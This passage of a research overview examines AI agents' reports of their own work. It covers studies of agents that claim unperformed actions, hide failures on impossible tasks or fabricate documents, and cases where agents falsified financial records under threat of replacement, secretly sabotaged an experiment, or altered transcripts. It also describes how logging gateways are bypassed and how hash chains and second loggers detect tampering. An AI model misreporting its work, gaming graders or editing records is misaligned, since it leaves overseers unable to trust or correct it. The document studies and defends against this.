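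Objections of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share that concerned false reports grew. This growth does not show that agents' reports got worse. If agents make fewer coding errors, false reports will form a larger share of the remaining objections even if there are no more of them than before. Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, and the growth in the share is not statistically significant within either type of session alone.

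Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what people regard as a failure when they hand work to an agent. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used an AI model to identify 6,623 descriptions of failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. They excluded cases in which the agent was not capable of the task.

In 17.3% of the descriptions, the agent had misrepresented something to the user. Most often, it reported an action that it had not performed as described, which accounted for 10.3% of all the failures. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files it had reported as finished. Some errors understated what the agent could do, as when an agent told its user that it could not send email although it had a working connection to Gmail.

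Mittal and colleagues put some misleading results in a different category, for agents that appear to succeed without achieving what the user wanted. One company judged a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. An agent in the coffee shop could similarly make its claim that it answered every complaint look true by marking complaints as answered too soon.

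The researchers warn against treating the Reddit figures as a measure of how often failures happen, and they surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents to test this. Each participant read short scenarios about five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced anything similar. The categories that people posted about most were not the ones that participants had experienced most, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

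Participants' recall was also unreliable. Before reading the scenarios, only about half could describe a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it. Participants also thought the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to notice, which suggests that complaint counts miss many of the worst cases.

### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

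Another way to test honesty is to make a task impossible and see whether the agent says so. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took the idea from management research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They tested 11 models on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law.

Their definition compares two assessments of the same task. Let g be the goal, R the agent's final report and τ (the Greek letter tau) the full record of what the agent did. A function Φ (phi) is 1 if its input indicates that the agent achieved the goal, and 0 if not. Upward deception occurs when

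Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since the function can only be 0 or 1, this happens only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Despite the word "deception", the definition does not require intent to deceive. It also excludes false details in reports on tasks the agent completed, which Yang and colleagues would count.

In one group of tasks, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but its tool for reading files did not work. On average, agents answered without acknowledging the problem 62.5% of the time. The figure was 27.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 97.5% for Kimi-k2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One agent looking for the dose of the medicine Xarelto recorded that it had found none but gave a specific number anyway.

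When the agent could read the file but the file did not contain the answer, the average rose to 76.4%. In a third group of tasks, the agent could not open the right file, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. Agents used the substitute without disclosing it 53.6% of the time.

In the remaining tasks, the agent had to download and save a document, and usually do further work on its contents, but either it had no download tool or the document did not exist. Agents failed to report the problem in 72.1% of the tasks without a tool and 60.7% of those with a non-existent document. When the document did not exist, they wrote a fake and passed it off as the real one in 45.0% of cases. In those cases, a reader who later asked to see the source would have found a file with the right name and plausible contents.

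The researchers judged these fakes leniently, counting an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the document was artificial, even inside the document itself. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so these percentages may not apply to agents in use now.

Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. Without this requirement, the share of answers that concealed the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a model from DeepSeek, and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2. The coffee shop's owner might create a similar effect with a weekly form that has boxes for sales and deliveries but nowhere to report problems.

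### When agents do admit failure

The same studies contain many honest reports. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 273 of their 435 reports. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted that 152 of their reviews were incomplete, and some of these admissions were precise. After reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 listed how many it had read from each folder and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A reader could have used this to decide what to check next.

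Some models were also honest about some impossible tasks. GPT-4.1 acknowledged the broken file reader 72.5% of the time. GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time it had to download a document that did not exist. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 concealed the failure 72.5% of the time, so an agent's honesty about one obstacle may be a poor guide to how it will report another.

Agents admitted failure more often when asked to, but they still concealed at least a quarter of their failures. Guo and colleagues added a few sentences to some of the file-reading tasks, telling agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal promptly. The rate of concealment fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for the DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2, and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5, another Chinese model.

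Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also gave agents a tool specifically for reporting failure. With it, agents concealed the broken file reader in 25.0% of cases, down from 92.5%, but concealment of a missing download tool fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%. An owner could easily add both the instructions and the tool, but would still need a way to find failures that the agent does not report.

### Why the percentages differ so much

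The main results range from 17.3% to 80.4%, but they are answers to different questions.

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | How the researchers identified a false report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews of files | Record of tool calls and an AI judge | 80.4% misleading |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with a broken file reader | An AI judge that knew the task was impossible | 62.5% concealed the failure |
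| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports from real work | Researchers compared claims with the log | 37.24% had an unfaithful claim |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a user objected | The user's objection, classified by an AI model | 22.58% involved a false report |
| Mittal and colleagues | Failures described on Reddit | The user's post, classified by an AI model | 17.3% involved misrepresentation |

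The two highest figures cover only runs in which the agent had already failed to do all the work. An agent can avoid a misleading report on a feasible task by finishing the job, and in about a third of the OverclaimBench runs it touched every file, but on an impossible task the only honest report admits failure. Across all 1,140 OverclaimBench runs, the misleading share is 54.6%, or 35.9% counting only explicit overclaims. The second figure is close to the SWE-chat result only by coincidence, because Yang and colleagues checked many kinds of claims in reports on ordinary work.

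Readers also need to know whether a percentage refers to claims or to whole reports. The coffee shop's Monday page contains four claims. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 34% of the pages would contain at least one error. The same agent might therefore seem much less accurate to someone who reads that a third of its reports are wrong than to someone who reads that a tenth of its claims are. Longer reports have more chances to contain an error, so a comparison between two agents should also account for how much each one writes.

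Studies of complaints cannot provide either kind of rate, because they leave out false reports that nobody noticed and divide by the number of other complaints rather than the number of reports. They are more useful for finding kinds of error that a researcher might not have thought to test for.

Some of the five studies share data or methods, so they don't independently confirm one finding. Yang and colleagues began their classification with episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labelled, and both teams used conversations from SWE-chat. Three of the five studies used AI models to decide whether a report was false or whether a user had complained about one, and a fourth used AI to sort posts. In the two studies of complaints, the researchers checked samples of the AI's decisions against human judgements. This makes those results more credible, but they could still share errors that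 the samples did not reveal.

### From code and documents to running a business

None of these studies examined a manager's regular reports on a business, which is their greatest limitation for anyone who employs an AI manager. The closest OverclaimBench task is about planning a software team's work. Guo and colleagues included questions from finance and medicine, but these were still tasks about finding and reading documents. Most of the Reddit communities were for people who write software or build AI systems.

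An AI manager's reports might be more accurate than these results suggest. The coffee shop's agent can copy its weekly sales, and the number of refunds if required, from the payment system, which is much easier than reviewing 519 documents.

But there are reasons to expect worse. A programmer often discovers a false report within minutes by running the software, as the user with the frozen plug-in did. The coffee shop's owner has no similar way to test the claim that the agent compared three suppliers. A one-page report on a whole week also summarises far more actions than a report on one programming task, and some of its claims may rely on helper agents' reports to the manager agent.

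The closest thing to an error rate for a business is Ratliff's impression that his agents at HurumoAI made up 10% of what they told him. He did not check a random sample of their statements against a record. To get a comparable measurement, researchers would have to select weekly reports from AI-run businesses in advance and check every claim against the till, the bank, the suppliers and the agent's log.

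## Why a report departs from what the agent did

The coffee shop's agent might falsely report that it compared three suppliers because it summarised a long week badly, because its training favoured reports that sound successful, because a helper agent wrongly told it that the comparison was done, or because the owner had threatened to replace it. The claim would read the same in every case, but each cause tends to put errors in different places. An owner who knows the causes therefore has a better idea of which claims to check.

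### Compression

A report has to be much shorter than the work it describes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much shorter reports are in SWE-chat, the collection of programmers' sessions that Yang and colleagues also used. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message to the programmer. An AI model split the final message into claims, and software then matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

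The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. This figure understates the reports' coverage, because the matching rule counts "I updated all twelve product pages" as a mention of one action. In a separate test, an AI model read only the report and listed the kinds of action that the text implied, such as reading or editing a file. These lists scored an average of 0.20 out of 1 when compared with the real log.

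When the work turned out badly, meaning programmers later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions. A reader therefore can't treat a brief report as a sign of bad work.

Leaving things out does not make a report false, but agents also abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. To find out whether reports then followed the plan or the log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each into a sequence of action types and calculated a "repair" index:

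Repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R is the report, P the plan and L the log. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing for gaps, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports all three steps, the first fraction is 3/3 because all three are in the plan, the second is 2/3 because only two are in the log, and the index is +1/3. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

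The index was positive in 38.7% of 2,327 sessions and its median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. The index tended to be higher when the agent departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the index cannot rise above zero. Better evidence comes from the sessions in which agents strayed furthest from the plan, where the typical report still resembled the plan more than the log.

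In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. In another, the agent said it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command to send them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that these agents may have believed they had reached the state they described. They also tried using an AI judge to measure how many claims lacked support, but the judge accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human coder accepted only 36%. They drew no conclusions from the judge's figure.

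An agent can make false claims when it condenses its work into a report, even if it has no motive to mislead. These errors are most likely after long jobs, at steps that the agent planned and then skipped. The coffee shop's agent may have planned on Wednesday to look at three price lists, stopped after one, and on Monday summarised the plan instead of the work it had done. An owner who keeps the plan can use it as a list of claims to check first.

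### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. If the grader cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training will reinforce habits that make work look finished.

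Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames poor grading for what it calls "apparent-success-seeking". It describes long, difficult tasks, mostly run with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in which the agents often skipped the harder parts and then gave a long list of what they had done. One agent ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages and still reported that the task was done.

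The author asked another agent to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. The existing tests still passed because they ran the unchanged code.

Agents tended to skip parts that they might get wrong and that a program could not easily check. The author tentatively suggests that graders rewarded agents for leaving out such parts without comment, since an attempt might have failed obviously. This is informed guesswork from one person's experience with unusually demanding work, and the author expects far fewer problems when a programmer closely supervises ordinary coding. The author gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar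 relative difficulty. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives firmer evidence about training. The researchers studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

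| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, because the documents always gave the leadership and the grader opposing preferences. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the higher rate. The percentages come from unfinished models and do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show that a model can become more responsive to its grader during training, and that its honesty may then depend on what it believes the grader wants.

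If a model has learnt to satisfy a grader, its errors should be most common where the grader could not check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes such errors. Anthropic used AI tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, and its clearest concern was confident answers that the model's reasoning did not support. In one episode, the model guessed B on a cube-folding puzzle because the puzzle looked familiar. It then told the user that B was the only option that kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, although its reasoning contained no such analysis.

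Most of these cases involved mathematics, but an AI manager could do something similar with any judgement that the owner cannot repeat. At the coffee shop, this kind of error is more likely in a statement that the agent chose the best supplier than in the sales total, which the owner can check against bank records.

### Relayed claims

When a manager agent repeats its helpers' reports to the owner, it can pass on a false statement that it did not invent.

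Internal reports and preliminary measurements at Anthropic suggested that Opus 5, when directing other agents, could pass their claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic disclosed this after asking another of its models, Mythos 5, to review a draft of the system card's section on Opus 5's behaviour, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to cover such settings in future. It did not publish a rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

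Redwood Research describes a case in which several agents worked separately on improving the same score, and the author asked another agent to combine their approaches and describe the differences. One approach got its high score by cheating. The combining agent's summary contained enough detail for a very careful reader to work this out, but did not clearly point it out, so the author wasted time having the agent build on that approach. When the author asked, the agent said at once that there was cheating.

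Checking a report against the agent's log can also miss an error that the agent repeats from another agent. Suppose a helper in the coffee shop answers 31 of 40 complaints and tells the manager agent that it answered them all. The manager agent repeats this in its Monday report. Its log contains the helper's message, so the claim appears to be supported. The owner would need the helper's log or the mailbox to find the nine unanswered complaints.

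Doubts can disappear in the same way. The helper might write that it had probably answered everything but that two emails had bounced, and the manager agent might shorten this to "all complaints answered". This may partly explain why, when Smyth and colleagues told agents to use helpers, the agents left fewer files unread but disclosed the remaining gaps less often. An owner who finds one relayed error should check everything else from the same helper, since one bad message can produce several false claims.

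### Pressure

People sometimes slant their reports when their jobs are at risk, and one informal experiment from mid-2025 tested whether an AI agent would do the same. The experimenters had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce financial analysis for a fictional company and told it to maximise the company's profits. It could read and write files and email, but it needed a person's permission to change a file. An internal message warned of quarterly automated evaluations and said a newer system would replace the agent if revenue turned negative.

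In 40% of the tests, the agent falsified data. It rewrote financial reports to show positive revenue when the company was losing money, and it told employees by email that the finances were stable.

The experimenters interpreted this as a form of self-preservation, but they had also told the agent to maximise financial performance, so it might have improved the figures even without the warning. Running the same tests without the warning would have separated the two explanations, but the published account includes no such comparison. It also omits the number of tests, so readers cannot tell how much chance could have affected the 40%.

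The model is also old, and the finance experiment drew on earlier Anthropic work in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those blackmail tests. The finance experiment shows that one agent could falsify accounts in these conditions, but is weak evidence about how current agents respond to threats.

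This case illustrates a danger that the other causes do not, because the agent changed the company's files as well as its messages. A manager who compared the two would have found that they agreed. Only a source the agent could not edit, such as the bank, would have revealed the losses.

If pressure affects an agent's reports, the errors should all make the agent look better and cluster in bad periods. Suppose the coffee shop's owner says a different system will take over if weekly sales fall below £4,000. A long run of weeks at just over £4,000, with almost none just under, would be a reason to check the reports against the bank statement. The owner would be safer not to tie the threat to a figure the agent can change.

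### Two reporters that score the same

Training that rewards appearances is an example of a more general problem, which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera so that people watching the screen believe it is safe, even though the AI may have enough information to tell that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers people's questions, to reveal what the AI knows.

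People can mark the reporter's answers correctly only when they know the truth themselves. A reporter could score well by putting the AI's knowledge into words, as its developers want, or by predicting what a person would believe after looking at the evidence. Whenever people can check an answer properly, that belief matches the truth, so both kinds of reporter give the same answers and receive the same marks.

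A small example shows how a report can differ from what the agent did. Suppose the coffee shop's owner has 100 yes-or-no questions for training a reporter. Ninety are about payments, which the owner can check against the bank statement. The other ten ask whether the agent compared three suppliers before an order. The agent did this for four of the ten orders but wrote in its notes that it did it for all of them, and the owner believes the notes.

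| Questions | Number | Marked correct for the truthful reporter | Marked correct for the belief-matching reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Comparisons that took place | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Comparisons that did not take place | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the owner marks only the payments, both reporters get 90 out of 90. If the owner also marks the supplier questions, the belief-matching reporter gets 100 out of 100 and the truthful one gets 94. Training would then favour the belief-matching reporter, which is wrong six times. Marking more questions makes the problem worse in this example, because the owner has no better evidence for the extra ones.

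The Alignment Research Center considered several remedies and looked for a counterexample to each. People could use AI assistants to investigate harder cases, but a sufficiently capable system might still have information that people could not work out even with that help. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, hoping that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person. However, translating a very large model's concepts into human terms might be more complicated than imitation. It might also take more computation, so penalising slow reporters could favour imitation too. Consistency tests might not catch a reporter that imitates a person, because a person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent with each other.

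The organisation wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so its counterexamples do not show that these remedies would fail on the systems companies build. Later experiments with such systems offer some help.

Højmark and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a model that follows its developer and one that follows its grader behave identically whenever the developer's aims match what the grader rewards. The usual remedy is to add training cases in which the two differ. They warn that this may fail, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new cases too. They instead use invented documents to change the model's beliefs about the grader, then observe whether its behaviour changes. The method distinguished early from late versions of o3, but it only measures the problem and does not turn a belief-matching reporter into a truthful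 one.

Researchers can also try to examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on its report. Anthropic did this after Opus 5 fetched a web page using a method its instructions prohibited and did not tell the user. A tool that converts internal activity into text produced text calling the action "deceptive" and "dishonest", and also text about how a grader might view it, although this was not a training session.

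The user would have learnt none of this from the model's answer. But such a tool also produces a kind of report, which Anthropic presents only as suggestive. Developers can test the tool on cases where they already know what the model is representing, but how well it works on other cases remains uncertain.

### Error and intent

A reviewer can usually leave open whether an agent meant to mislead, because a false claim needs correcting either way.

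Intent is also hard to establish. Redwood Research's post reports that its author had never seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Agents that had claimed to be finished typically admitted that they were not as soon as the author asked whether they had followed all the instructions. It is reassuring that they did not defend the false claim, but their admissions also suggest that the information was available to them when they wrote the report.

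An agent's reasoning sometimes contains evidence that it meant a report to mislead. While answering a multiple-choice accounting question, Opus 5 calculated a result of 3,300, which was not among the options. It picked another answer and presented a calculation that appeared to lead there. In its reasoning, it had noted that one of the figures would expose the inconsistency and had written, "So I'll omit the detailed current liabilities total." Anthropic found that fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored were at least this misleading about how the model had reached its answer.

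Lynch and colleagues describe a more serious case from a simulation. An agent at a fictional AI project objected to an experiment, secretly changed it so it would have no effect, and reported a routine success. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left out any local changes. The agent's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, made secret changes in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20 runs, and ten other models in none of 200 runs.

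The researchers had searched for situations that would produce such failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often agents do this at work, but they show that an agent can write a false report to hide something it did on purpose.

Intent matters most when a reviewer checks some claims and draws conclusions about the rest. Suppose the coffee shop's agent makes 100 claims, ten of them false, and the owner checks 20. If the agent is careless and its errors fall at random, the owner will find two on average and can estimate that there are about ten. If the agent is hiding something and knows which 20 claims the owner will check, it can put all ten falsehoods among the other 80. The owner will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the whole report is accurate. The agent would lose this advantage if the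 owner chose the 20 unpredictably.

The owner cannot infer the agent's intent from the pattern of its errors. If graders never checked the agent's supplier comparisons, most of its false claims may be about suppliers even though it has no plan to deceive. Accurate sales figures would then be no evidence that its supplier claims are accurate, even if the owner is sure that the agent is not hiding anything.

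Intent also affects what the owner should do after finding a false claim. If the agent misread a helper's message, the owner can give it clearer instructions or access to the mailbox. If it knowingly concealed an action, clearer instructions may not help much. The owner should restrict what the agent can do without approval and recheck its earlier reports, including those that passed a check the agent could have predicted.

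## Logs the AI cannot write or alter

An owner can recheck old reports only if the records behind them have survived unchanged, and agents sometimes try to alter those records. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) says that independent investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and argues that evidence about agents should not depend only on records they can influence.

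Hash chains and similar seals protect a record only after the harness has written it. To find entries that were false or missing from the start, an owner needs a second writer that records the same events.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. For commonly used functions such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, software calculates each log entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

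Suppose the coffee shop's harness logs three refunds and fingerprints them with a much simpler rule. For each one, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount refunded in pounds and keeps the last three digits. The first refund has no previous fingerprint, so the calculation starts from 0.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 0 × 7 + 20 = 20 | 020 |
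| 2 | £35 | 20 × 7 + 35 = 175 | 175 |
| 3 | £15 | 175 × 7 + 15 = 1,240 | 240 |

Later, someone changes the second refund to £5. Anyone who repeats the calculation for that entry now gets 145, but the log still has 175. If they replace 175 with 145, the third entry no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 030 instead of 240. If they also change 240 to 030, the log is consistent again, but the owner could still detect the change by comparing the log's last fingerprint with a copy of the original, 240, kept where that person could not reach it.

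The simple rule is not secure, because a refund of £1,035 would also give the second entry the fingerprint 175. Real hash functions make such matches impractical to find.

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint, held by another party, and it covers every entry before it. The coffee shop could send one to its accountant each night. The accountant would learn nothing about the customers from it, but could later check whether the entries it covers had changed.

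A digital signature lets anyone with the public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed that exact text, though the text may still be false. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that combines signatures, outside timestamps and a log that only accepts additions. He warns that whoever looks after the key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

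To get an outside timestamp, the harness sends a fingerprint of the record to a separate service, which returns a signed statement of the time. As Brömme points out, this proves that the record existed by then, but not when the event happened. If the agent writes an entry on Friday about a phone call on Monday, the timestamp will show Friday's date. The owner will at least know that the entry has no timestamp from the time of the call.

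| Protection | What a checker can detect | Whom or what the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the harness | A change that leaves later fingerprints inconsistent | Whoever could recalculate the whole chain |
| Signature | A change by anyone without the private key | The holder of the key |
| Outside timestamp | A record that someone wrote later than they claim | The timestamp service |
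| Checkpoint held by another party | Any change to earlier entries, including a complete rewrite | The party that holds the checkpoint |

None of these protections can reveal an event that the harness never wrote down.

### Tests on altered logs

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for agents and measured what each protection added. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two entries.

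| Tampering | Plain log | With a hash chain | With sealed batches as well | With outside checkpoints as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0 of 10 detected | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain did not detect edits to the final entry or its deletion, because no later entry depends on it. The recorder fixes this by sealing events in batches of 100. It combines the fingerprints of a batch in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any entry in the batch, including the last, changes the final fingerprint. A checker can also confirm a single entry using about seven other fingerprints, without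 seeing the other 99 entries.

A forked log has two versions that agree up to some point and then differ. A dishonest shop might show one version to its owner and the other to the tax office. Each version passes every internal check, so an inspector who sees only one has no reason to suspect that another exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected forks by publishing a fingerprint of each batch of log entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The forked versions did not match the published fingerprints.

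Recording an event typically took about 48 millionths of a second. The researchers estimated that publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper blockchains. Entries written since the last checkpoint remain exposed. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected, while the coffee shop's nightly message to its accountant would leave up to a day of them unprotected.

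Few shops would need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal checks. A timestamp service or a shared public log may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain if two organisations already agree on an auditor. The researchers recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust, but they did not test the alternatives side by side.

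The perfect scores are unsurprising because the mathematics guarantees most of them and the researchers chose which kinds of tampering to test. They also state that completeness is not a design goal for the recorder.

### Making gaps visible

Numbering log entries can reveal when one is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing "witnesses", programs outside the agents' control, wherever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers the events it detects, so if the log later contains entries 40 and 42 but not 41, an entry is missing.

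Gaps in the numbering reveal missing entries only if each event is numbered before anyone can drop it. If the coffee shop's harness numbers its own entries and never records the eleventh refund, it will give number 11 to the next refund and leave no gap. The proposal is also unbuilt and untested, and it covers only the channels that have a witness.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) shows how easily an agent can act outside the channel that a log covers. The system puts a gateway on a separate computer for which the agent has no password. The gateway approves or refuses each tool call it receives and logs its decision. In tests with two agent systems, Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools for files, commands and web pages switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log. Anyone who relies on such a log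 has to switch off the other routes. In the coffee shop, a complete list of payments from the company card would miss any payments the agent made through an online wallet.

### What existing agent logs can prove

In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for running coding agents and found that the harness was the only writer of records in every one. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that the software only adds to, and one of these included a checksum, but the harness calculated it.

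An AI model did this review by reading the source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. The review could not include products without public source code, such as Claude Code. Commercial tools for tracing agents' work seem to have the same weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that used cryptography to reveal changes to stored traces.

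Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would expose a dishonest harness. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a harness called aider and made aider write false entries while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement the model had never produced, saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after they were written.

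Records can also have gaps when nobody is being dishonest. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model to send one, but records neither the model's message nor the rejection. It also rejects and omits calls with unrecognised settings. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, with gaps in 19 runs.

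The harness had refused nearly all of these calls, so a reader would still get a fair idea of what the agent did, but not of what it tried to do. The coffee shop's owner would probably want to know about a £3,000 payment that the agent attempted and the software blocked. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### Whether a careful reader can tell

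Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader would notice something wrong in a record that has no outside check. They used 140 runs in which agents worked on fourteen programming tasks. Three AI models read the records, the output of the failing test from before each run, and the final code changes.

With the records, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the software fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of them exceeded 17% when they had only the final code.

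But the models overstated how much independent evidence they had. They had to quote a passage for each answer and mark whether it rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The researchers used fixed rules to work out who had written each passage. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87% of its citations as having such support, but only 69% had it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 96% and 41%. Human volunteers agreed with the rules on 82 of 100 sampled passages, so errors in the rules are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

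The researchers next altered each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing one item. They refined the changes until a version of Claude, shown both copies side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. The readers then judged each copy without seeing the other.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
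| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less useful than it looks because Gemini also flags many unaltered records. If an owner gave it 100 records, five of them altered, it would flag about four of the altered records and 40 of the unaltered ones. Claude would flag about two altered records and five unaltered ones, so the owner would have far fewer to investigate but would miss more than half of the alterations.

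The human panel was 20 volunteers from the researchers' own institution. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided. Professional auditors might do better, but the subtle changes would be hard for anyone with only one copy to spot. Claude noticed small changes about as often as large ones.

Omissions were especially hard to spot. The researchers also showed Claude the records from the dishonest aider harness and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. It objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. It objected to all 14 records with an invented statement about tests, probably because they contained no output from such tests. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's report all 14 times. An owner who asks an AI to summarise the log may therefore get the false claim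 without a warning.

### How the second writer works

To run an agent, a harness must exchange messages with the model and act on files or other software. Dai and colleagues placed a second logger at both points. It records every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, as well as every program the harness starts and every file that changes.

These entries go into a separate ledger, which the harness cannot edit. The ledger has its own hash chain and outside timestamps. The chain is more useful here than in the harness's log because it protects an account the harness did not write. A small program also copies the harness's record as it grows, so a later edit will make the record differ from the copy.

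Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record item by item, checking each message or tool output, for example. The harness omitted any item that appears only in the ledger, and invented or altered any that appears only in its record.

Each record format needs a short rule for dividing its records into items. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. Apart from these rules, the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code.

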